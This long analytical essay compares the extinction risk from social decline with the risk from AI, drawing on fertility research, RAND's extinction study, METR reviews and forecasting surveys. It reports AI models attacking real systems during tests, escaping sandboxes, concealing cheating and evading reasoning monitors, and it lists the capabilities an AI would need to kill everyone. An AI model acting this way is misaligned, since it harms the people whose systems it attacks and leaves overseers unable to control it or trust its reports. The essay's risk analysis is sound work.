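Europe's population gradually recovered after the Black Death, but survivors of a modern collapse might have too few children for that to happen again. *Population After a Catastrophe*, written by a researcher at the charity CEARCH, argues that people would keep their attitudes to family size after their society collapsed, so a woman who had planned to have one or two children would not suddenly want five. Births might rise for a while as contraceptives ran out and pensions disappeared, but if people rebuilt quickly,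 fertility would soon fall again.

*Population After a Catastrophe* considers a hypothetical disaster that leaves 1 billion people alive. If women each had four children who survived to adulthood, the population would double every generation and reach 8 billion in three generations. The same recovery would take about 800 years at the pace of Europe's recovery from the Black Death, and about 2,000 years at the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500. The paper finds a smaller boom most likely, with the population peaking well below the roughly 10 billion that the UN expects for this century and then declining.

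A lower population peak would leave less time to reverse low fertility, but perhaps not much less. At 1.5 children per woman, a population that peaked at 2 billion instead of 10 billion would reach any given low point about 145 years sooner, in a decline lasting more than a thousand years. If people were relying on a technical solution, having fewer researchers might matter more than having less time.

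The author does not think low fertility would drive the survivors to extinction. In the comments, they argue that if the population fell to a few thousand, people could not maintain a complex society, so life and family size would come to resemble those of ancient times and the population would grow again. That seems right, because the attitudes behind low fertility developed in societies with schools, careers and contraception, and someone born 100 years after those disappeared would have little reason to share those attitudes.

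The argument still matters for how bad a collapse would be. In 2025 Alexandrie and Eden showed that a common reason for giving extinction special priority, that it alone wipes out all future generations, depends on the population recovering at least partly from lesser disasters. If the population never recovered, a disaster that killed 99% of people might prevent nearly as many future lives as one that killed everyone, though this would not make extinction any more likely.

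### What a long record of survival can show

Humans have already lived through ice ages, eruptions and epidemics. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this record to limit the risk from all natural causes together, including any that nobody has identified. If the annual extinction rate is μ, then:

chance of surviving t years = e^(−μt)

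*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving that long would be only 10%, so the true risk is probably lower. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower than that. The genus *Homo* originated about two million years ago, and using the same 10% chance of survival over that period gives an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century.

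One objection is that only survivors can study humanity's record of survival, so the record might reflect luck rather than safety. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this with several models of how long a species takes to develop science. If the danger had been very high, the few lucky species that developed science would usually have done so early, whereas humans took a long time. In their simplest model, this bias changes the limits on the extinction rate by less than a factor of two. It becomes severe only if science almost always takes close to 200,000 years to appear, which they find implausible because some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread elsewhere.

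The limit applies only to dangers that have not grown over that time. By the same 10% standard, surviving 81 years with nuclear weapons rules out only an annual risk above about 2.8%. The four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out almost nothing. Humanity's record of surviving every earlier technology barely applies to AI, so it is a poor reason to dismiss the danger.

The same limitation makes humanity's survival record less reassuring about a modern collapse. Humanity survived the fall of Rome when most people grew food close to home and nobody could build a nuclear weapon or alter a virus. It has never faced the failure of a worldwide industrial economy on which billions of people depend for food. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite researcher Seth Baum's related warning that the survival record doesn't show how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern society. Fertility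 below replacement across the whole world would also be new, so the record doesn't cover that either.

When a risk has only a short record, estimates have to rest on how the danger would work, though the short record doesn't itself show that the risk is high. For collapse, much of the evidence about how it would work is reassuring, because stored food, farmland and distance would protect some people even if no one had lived through such an event before.

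### Slow decline and sudden collapse

Social decline would probably unfold over generations, which would give people more time to adapt than a sudden disaster would. Farmers could change their crops and methods before imports stopped, whereas a sudden collapse would leave billions of people needing a new source of food within months. Older workers could train replacements, and a region in trouble could learn from one that had coped better. If the cause were low fertility, people would have dozens of generations to respond.

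In a slow decline, skills can disappear without anyone noticing until the last person who had them retires. States might also keep their weapons and laboratories long after losing the ability to guard them properly. That stage could be more dangerous than the collapse itself, because a declining state with working missiles could use weapons of mass destruction across the world, while Rodriguez doubts that survivors who could barely feed themselves would be able to.

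### What would make a collapse terminal

In the invented example near the start of this comparison, social decline would be a likelier cause of extinction than AI only if more than one collapse in twenty killed everyone. Nothing in the historical record or in Rodriguez's analysis suggests a share that high for collapses caused by social decline alone. It is not obvious how low birth rates, crime, loneliness or bankrupt governments could kill the last self-sufficient communities. Something else would have to reach those communities, and their attempts to adapt would have to fail.

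ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine after smoke blocked the sun. Another team of modellers expects much less smoke. Even if the higher estimate is right, billions would survive, and Rodriguez notes that the cooling would be milder in the southern hemisphere and would last no more than about ten years. War could turn a gradual decline into a sudden collapse, but it would probably not kill everyone on its own.

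**Engineered disease.** A natural pandemic is unlikely to cause extinction, because it would have to infect nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them. A designed pathogen might come closer, especially if it spread widely before causing symptoms. It might reach most of the world if released while aircraft were still flying, but after a collapse many groups would have no contact with the rest. "Mirror bacteria", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life, might not need such contact to spread. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them, warning that they could evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants and spread through the environment. This would threaten isolated farmers and their crops as well as cities.

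Sienicki and Sienicki note that a permanent outcome can arrive during a catastrophe rather than after it, so extinction from AI would not necessarily require a failed recovery first. Unlike a bomb or a virus, a sufficiently capable AI system might be able to change its plans in response to what survivors did. But it would need electricity, working computers and a way to repair them. A collapse that deprived people of power stations and chip factories would deprive the AI of them too, unless it could already run them without human help.

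## The case for AI-driven extinction, held to the same tests

The argument that AI will end humanity also depends on a series of steps, and anyone who faults the social-decline argument for missing steps should check for them here too. The AI argument has five premises.

1. Developers build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Some of these systems are misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers and users did not intend.
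3. The misaligned systems gain the means to act on a large scale.
4. Safeguards fail to stop them.
5. The result kills everyone or ends human control for good.

The fifth premise covers both the end of human control and human extinction. Ending human control is probably easier, since a system could take over without reaching every isolated village. Evidence that AI could disempower people is therefore not necessarily evidence that it could make them extinct.

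### A cautious version and a near-certain one

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the best-known careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He made six claims about the years up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms people at important tasks | 65% |
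| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has lost power permanently | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither figure is a probability of extinction, because his fifth claim is about power and could be true even if everyone survived.

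Carlsmith expects some systems to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. A system that needs to finish a task will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that the danger therefore doesn't depend on a system hating people or being conscious. They add that not every capable system would necessarily seek power, since that depends on its goals and on the limits people place on it.

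Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend a much stronger version in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their main argument concerns the second premise. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it behaves well, rather than by writing its goals, and many different goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to natural selection, which favoured people who left descendants but still produced people who invented contraception. They expect a system with superhuman abilities to pursue some goal that nobody chose, and they think developers would have no second chance if they got it wrong.

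In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, on the book's website, they say such an AI would most likely use up the Earth for resources and wipe people out in the process. They don't claim complete certainty, and they mean the book's title as a warning like one you would shout to a friend about to drink poison.

The comparison with natural selection shows that a training process can produce goals very different from what it rewards, but not how often this happens or how far the goals diverge. Developers can also examine a system, test it and retrain it, which natural selection could not do. For extinction to be nearly certain, all of those corrections would have to fail, and the analogy can't show that they will.

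Sienicki and Sienicki want separate evidence for each step, but they also warn against treating the chain of steps as the only route to catastrophe. A catastrophe could start with a misaligned system, misuse, careless organisations or competition between developers. Blocking one step reduces the risk only from the routes that need it, so multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities leaves out some of the danger from AI.

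### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

Most accounts of AI risk skip over the fifth premise. RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy, examined it in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They considered only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a collapse with survivors as extinction.

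**Nuclear war.** The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would most likely survive. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs did, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland.

**Engineered disease.** Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave far more survivors than Vermeer thinks humanity would need to recover. His team judged that a designed combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them. Vermeer calls this a plausible extinction threat, but according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team reported that it could not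 determine whether extinction was likely by this route and could not rule it out.

**Changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries, and enough of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat that might disprove the team's hypothesis. It also says that AI's contribution is unclear, so this route, physically the clearest of the three, has the weakest connection to AI.

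The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction by any of these routes:

- the objective of killing everyone
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. The Sociable notes that combining methods would make extinction easier, because a disease would not need to be quite as lethal if something else killed the survivors.

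Critics of RAND's study object that a hostile AI would have no reason to start by killing everyone. It could take control first, which requires far fewer deaths. In May 1940 German bombs killed around a thousand people in Rotterdam, about one in 9,000 of the Dutch population, and the Dutch army surrendered within a day. Once in control, an AI could kill the remaining people as slowly as it liked, and could even force people to do some of the work. The study therefore applies more to a sudden attack than to a takeover followed by extinction.

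RAND's first condition, an intent to cause extinction, is also open to dispute. Humans have unintentionally driven many species extinct by taking the land they lived on, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to do the same to us. But a system that covered the planet with its own machinery would still need physical control and independence from human labour, so at least two of RAND's conditions apply to their scenario.

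RAND's list may be incomplete, because it covers three methods that people already know about and a superhuman AI might find others. A beginner can predict losing to a chess champion without predicting a single move. But that prediction relies on fixed rules and a long record of champions beating beginners, and nobody knows how much physical power extra intelligence would give an AI. An unspecified method may exist, but it can't be tested, and a defender of the social-decline argument could appeal to one just as easily.

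### How fast capabilities are growing

The first premise has the most evidence. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent about 11 weeks in 2026 examining internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. On benchmarks, the company seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before.

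METR's researchers think much of the acceleration comes from using AI to do AI research. The social-decline argument also needs a cause that grows stronger as the trend continues, but it has none apart from Hanson's untested theory.

The checklist for social statistics is just as useful here. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR warned the gains might be limited to tasks that a computer can mark, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress. But METR confidently ruled out the growth of computing power as the explanation. Capabilities are also becoming harder to measure, according to the title of METR's next update (Kinniment, Shetty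 and colleagues, 2026).

Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones without human help, less than a year away. Extending a short trend in the same way also produced the forecast of extinction from low birth rates by 2394. The AI forecast at least has a mechanism, and it will soon be easy to check.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, found that existing AI systems could not end human control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of those abilities have since appeared, in limited forms, in incidents that developers disclosed.

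### Misaligned behaviour on record

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic first thought these were mainly operational mistakes and that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. On closer study, it found two faults in the models themselves. They interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and they kept pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. For the worst incident, researchers reran the model from various points and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often,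 but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In a simulated version of the incident, the same model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The newer models did so only after noting that the environment was simulated, so the test may not predict what they would do to real systems.

These incidents support only part of the second premise. The models ignored limits that their developers wanted them to respect, but they didn't pursue anything beyond the exercise, coordinate with each other or try to hide what they had done. Recklessly trying to finish an assigned task is very different from secretly planning to take power, but it could still be dangerous in a much more capable system, since Carlsmith's argument requires only a goal that resources would help achieve.

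Counts of AI incidents, like crime and mental health statistics, depend partly on how hard people look. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and a fourth when it noticed a group that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Some of the apparent surge in AI incidents in 2026 therefore comes from companies looking for them. The wider search relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so a fault common to the models could have hidden some cases. METR has begun an independent investigation.

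Other cases show that the problem extends beyond one company and one configuration error. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI had already disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a British government test in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

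AI agents have also concealed their behavior. According to Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, agents in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, communicated covertly and covered up cheating. The essay still finds little evidence that the agents were acting of their own volition, and it objects to describing software as if it had desires. That objection is weaker than it seems, because the harm depends on what a system does, whether or not it has desires.

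### Whether safeguards would hold

Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the break-ins. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. But a monitor that looks for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning would have missed the worst incident, because it took the reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. Tests before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

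Other safeguards have weakened or failed for more ordinary reasons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an 11-month lapse that did not require scheming by an AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to take control. It is hard to tell whether a model that scores well on alignment tests has good goals or has only learned to pass the tests.

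In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that rating for METR, an outside organization, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on safeguards or alignment training, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

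Much therefore depends on the premise that is changing fastest. The case for safety in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is itself a chain of claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and a later one is that if severe misalignment has gone undetected throughout a model's behaviour, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If growing capabilities make the first claim untrue, the case will rest more heavily on weaker ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but suggested that those models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

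Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. There are no agreed units for measuring this gap, and it can widen for a while without causing a disaster if the safety margin is large enough. The 2026 evidence suggests that capabilities are growing faster, but it doesn't show how much margin is left. The evidence also concerns catastrophic harm in general, so it has almost no bearing on whether anything would kill the last survivors.

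### Reasons to doubt the chain

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. The last stage is slow because organisations have to change how they work, and it is slowest in uses where a mistake could kill someone.

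Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A very capable system can do little without access to anything important, and they doubt that a business would give sweeping powers to a system that hadn't proved reliable in smaller roles. They would control AI with familiar methods such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs. Anthropic's new blocking monitors are an example of such methods working.

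Slow adoption may not protect against dangerous AI systems, because they could do harm before society adopts them. The recorded break-ins happened during testing, and AI is already speeding up research inside the companies that build it. Hospitals and power companies could adopt AI very slowly without delaying either. A system that behaves well in small roles because it recognises that it is being tested would also earn undeserved trust.

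*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 paper by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consumption, or by altering the environment, and that none of these applies to AI, which depends on people for its electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would presumably recognise this dependence and try to preserve us. It could do without people only if machines ran everything from mines and shipping to power stations and chip factories. Reaching that point would take a long time, and people could intervene at every major step.

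AI does depend on people to maintain it, which fits RAND's condition that an AI must be able to survive without human maintainers. A system whose goal is to keep running therefore has a strong reason not to kill everyone now, but it also has a reason to cooperate until automation is complete, so good behaviour in the meantime would not be reassuring. The checkpoints also help only if people stop at them. Each step towards automation would make money for somebody, and a country that refused to take one might expect a rival to take it.

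A useful prediction does follow from this argument, though. If AI-driven extinction is becoming possible, people should first see machines running and repairing much of an industrial economy by themselves, which would be far easier to notice than a hidden goal.

### Turning doubts into a probability

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask sceptics to say how humanity will survive. They identify four main ways it could, each with its own difficulty.

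- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI may help to improve AI, and even without superhuman intelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research. The ban would have to be worldwide and very long-lasting, although every country could gain by breaking it.
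- **Alignment.** Powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying us. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict because resources are scarce and people plan to control AI.
- **Oversight.** People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. If there were a 0.1% chance of a fatal lapse each year, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one in a thousand years.

To get a probability, take each possibility in turn, assume that the earlier ones have failed, and estimate the chance that this one saves us. Call these chances s₁ to s₄. Then:

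P(doom) = (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × (1 − s₃) × (1 − s₄)

A person who gives each layer a 50% chance of working should put the probability of doom at about 6%. At 70% each it is 0.8%, and at 90% it is 0.01%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident. That depends on what counts as significant, since 70% confidence in each layer isn't obviously unreasonable and puts the risk below 1%.

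Like Carlsmith's formula, this one multiplies the chances that things go wrong, so adding steps lowers the total. The useful difference is that a sceptic has to defend a particular reason for expecting survival, rather than just call doom speculative.

The layers can also share a weakness. Suppose there is a 90% chance that every layer is 90% reliable, and a 10% chance that the problem is so hard that every layer is only 20% reliable. The average reliability is 83%, and using that average for every layer gives a risk of 0.08%. The correct figure is about 4%, almost all of it from the hard case. Anthropic's worst incident is a small example, because the biased reasoning that led the model to continue also misled a monitor.

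These figures can't be compared directly with a probability of extinction this century, because Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as doom. For literal extinction, RAND's work suggests a fifth layer, the difficulty of killing everyone.

### The two chains side by side

| Test | Social decline | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measured trend | Decades of records. Fertility has fallen almost everywhere, but several other trends have reversed. | Rapid growth in capabilities, though it is getting harder to measure. Misaligned behaviour in tests. |
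| Cause that feeds on itself | Possibly cultural drift, which is hard to test | AI speeding up AI research, with some direct evidence |
| Worldwide reach | Shown only for low fertility | Possible, because many copies of a system could act everywhere at once |
| Precedent | Many failed states and several deep collapses, all with survivors | None |
| Route to killing everyone | None shown, unless fertility stays low in every community for many centuries | Engineered disease or extreme heating, or a takeover followed by either |
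| Weakest link | From institutional failure to the death of the last communities | From reckless behaviour in tests to a system that can defeat people and survive without them |
| Time to respond | Generations | Unknown, and possibly short |

The two arguments lack different kinds of evidence. Worse figures for crime, loneliness or trust would add little to the case for extinction through social decline, because nobody has shown how such decline would kill the last self-sufficient communities. There are possible explanations of how AI could kill them, but evidence is lacking on what goals future systems will have, what people will let them control and whether machines can maintain themselves. Better tests and advances in robotics could considerably raise or lower the estimated risk from AI within a few years.

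## What forecasts and probability estimates can settle

Many people have given numerical estimates of the danger from AI, but hardly anyone has done so for social decline. The existing estimates are also of different things, so it matters exactly what each group of forecasters was estimating.

### The main estimates

The most thorough attempt to collect estimates is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in scored tournaments, and 80 experts in fields related to existential risk. They wrote forecasts with reasons, debated them in teams and could then revise them. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall results, and Rose Hadshar and the institute summarise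 the results on AI.

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, in what was then the largest survey of AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a regular panel since 2025. According to its *Introducing LEAP*, the panel has over 300 AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Ord's figures, from his 2020 book *The Precipice*, are his own judgments.

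| Estimate | Outcome | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 1% |
| Tournament, experts | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, AI experts | Extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | No date | 5% |
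| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people in five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 2100 | 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | 2120 | 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from any cause | 2120 | 1 in 6 |

All the group figures are medians, so they don't show how widely individual estimates differed. The middle 90% of the tournament's estimates for extinction from AI ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

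The forecasts also cover different outcomes. The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction, while Ord's figures are for the broader category of existential catastrophe. This accounts for part of the gap Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, where Ord's total is 16 times the superforecasters'. Question wording also affects the estimates. When AI Impacts asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, the median was 5%. It was 10% when the question specified that the cause was people's inability to control AI, although that should be no more likely.

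"Catastrophe" is an even looser word. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk to each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to democracy or privacy would each have qualified. The tournament's definition requires about 800 million deaths, which helps explain why the panel's estimates sound far more alarming than anything in the table.

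The tournament's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% vs. 2.13%) but much less likely to cause extinction (0.074% vs. 0.38%). As a rough guide, dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests that they expected about 18% of AI catastrophes to kill nearly everyone, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. Alexander guesses that this is because an AI could deliberately hunt down survivors.

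### What forecasters have said about social decline

None of these results includes a probability of extinction or collapse from social decline. The closest questions are about social conditions, and forecasters did not expect them to get much worse. In 2019, 86% of Americans told Gallup they were very or fairly happy, the lowest share in 71 years of polling. Bridget Williams, who summarised the tournament's less specialised questions, reports that superforecasters expected the share to be 87% in 2100 and experts expected 85%. Forecasters were also asked when half of American adults would say they expected to have no children, or no more, because of worry about the long-term future. The median answer was the year 2700 among superforecasters and 2400 among experts. Both groups expected the share of people living under autocracy to fall from about 71% in 2022.

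The 2026 panel's forecasts for happiness were similar. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 out of 10 in 2025, and that most groups expected it to be 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040. Experts were gloomier about politics. In the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), they gave about a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Forecasters who expected a general social breakdown would presumably have given different answers, though none of these forecasts measures the risk of collapse.

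Subtracting the superforecasters' estimates for specific causes from their estimate for all causes can't show whether they ranked social decline above or below AI. Their medians for extinction from AI, nuclear war, disease and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, and their median for all causes is 1%. That leaves about half a percentage point, slightly more than they gave AI. But medians from separate questions don't have to add up, and the remainder would also have to cover unknown technologies and combinations of disasters.

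The questions about catastrophe don't help either, because they exclude slow depopulation. If the world settled at 1.5 children per woman, its population would eventually fall by about 5.4% every five years. It could lose 90% of its people in about 200 years, even if everyone died of old age, without ever meeting the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. Alexander notes that the five-year limit also excludes the Mongol conquests and the Black Death, whose deaths were spread over decades.

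Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a question that could in principle cover a decline caused by low fertility, because it is about population rather than deaths. In 2024 its users gave a 35% chance that the population would shrink by at least 10% in some five-year period by 2100 (*By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, 2018). Low births alone would cause such a fall only if the whole world averaged about 1.1 children per woman for long enough that the large older generations had died. Metaculus users disagree with the superforecasters, since their 35% is about four times the superforecasters' 9% even though, with today's births, a 10% fall in population would take more deaths than the tournament's definition requires.

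Another Metaculus question is about whether humanity would go extinct within 20 years of its population falling below 400 million, if that happens by 2100. The forecast, from only 36 people, was 30%. In the example near the start, social decline would be the more likely cause of extinction if 5% of collapses led to it, and 30% is well above that. But low birth rates could not plausibly shrink humanity by 95% this century, so these forecasters presumably had war, disease or AI in mind.

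### Turning a century's risk into a yearly one

Estimates with different deadlines are easier to compare as a hazard rate, or risk per year. If the hazard rate h is constant for n years, then:

total risk = 1 − (1 − h)^n

The tournament's AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. If the risk is the same every year, that is 1 − 0.97^(1/78), or about 0.04% a year. At that rate, the risk over a thousand years would be 32%.

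But the same experts did not believe the rate was constant. Their forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply quite different risks at different times, as do the superforecasters' forecasts.

| Period | AI experts, risk per year | Superforecasters, risk per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–2030 | 0.0025% | 0.00001% |
| 2030–2050 | 0.054% | 0.0015% |
| 2050–2100 | 0.039% | 0.007% |

The danger from AI depends on what systems can do and who controls them, so it should rise as capabilities grow. It could then fall a long way if people learned to build such systems safely. The yearly risk of extinction from low fertility, by contrast, is zero for the rest of this century and stays close to zero until the population is tiny. Spreading either risk evenly over the years would therefore put much of it in the wrong century.

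Superforecasters and experts both seem to expect later centuries to be safer than this one. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, extinction would become as likely as not by about the year 7400, but their median forecast for that point was the year 15,000. For the experts, a constant risk gives about 2900, but their forecast was 6261.

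The public's answers were harder to interpret. In a separate survey, college graduates estimated that humans would go extinct in the year 2500 but expected only 9 billion more births, a total the world would reach in about 70 years at its present rate. A commenter on Williams's summary suspects that people imagined a disaster and gave its date.

### Multiplying the steps

The figures below are invented, and concern extinction by 2100. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

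| Social decline | Probability | AI | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad trends last for decades | 50% | Developers build AI far more capable than people | 80% |
| They break institutions in major countries | 10% | Some systems are misaligned | 40% |
| The breakdown spreads worldwide | 10% | Those systems gain the means to act on a large scale | 30% |
| Every surviving community dies out | 0.1% | Safeguards fail | 30% |
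| | | The result kills everyone | 15% |
| **Product** | **0.0005%** | **Product** | **0.43%** |

On these numbers extinction from AI is about 860 times as likely, but that ratio is much less solid than it looks.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that modern societies are far more fragile than they seem. If they are, each of the last three steps towards extinction from social decline is 5.5 times as likely as in the table, and if they aren't, each is half as likely. The average probability of each step stays the same, but the overall probability of extinction from social decline rises to 0.0084%, about 17 times as high, because the steps now tend to happen together.

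The AI estimate has the same problem. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that advanced AI is very hard to control, and that the middle three steps have probabilities of 85%, 75% and 75% if it is, and 25%, 15% and 15% if it isn't. The averages again match the table, but the product rises from 0.43% to 1.5%.

Each chain also leaves out other routes to extinction. If a war between failing states had a 0.01% chance of killing everyone, it would more than double the total for social decline. A 0.5% chance that people deliberately use AI to cause extinction would raise the AI total by a third. After all these changes, AI is still about 110 times as likely as social decline to cause extinction, down from 860 times. When multiplying the steps in a chain gives a very small probability, that estimate depends mostly on which routes its author left out.

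To reverse the order in the original table, you would have to believe that about 86% of worldwide breakdowns kill everyone, or make an equally large change elsewhere.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. The biggest surprise was that AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%.

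Forecasters also underestimated AI progress after 2022. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a good rule would have been to expect what they promised in six months to take six to 18 months.

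Some groups of forecasters did better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the best result on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. The forecasts for computer use and cybersecurity were too low.

Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the panel's superforecasters raised their average rating of how important AI will be by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, while experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

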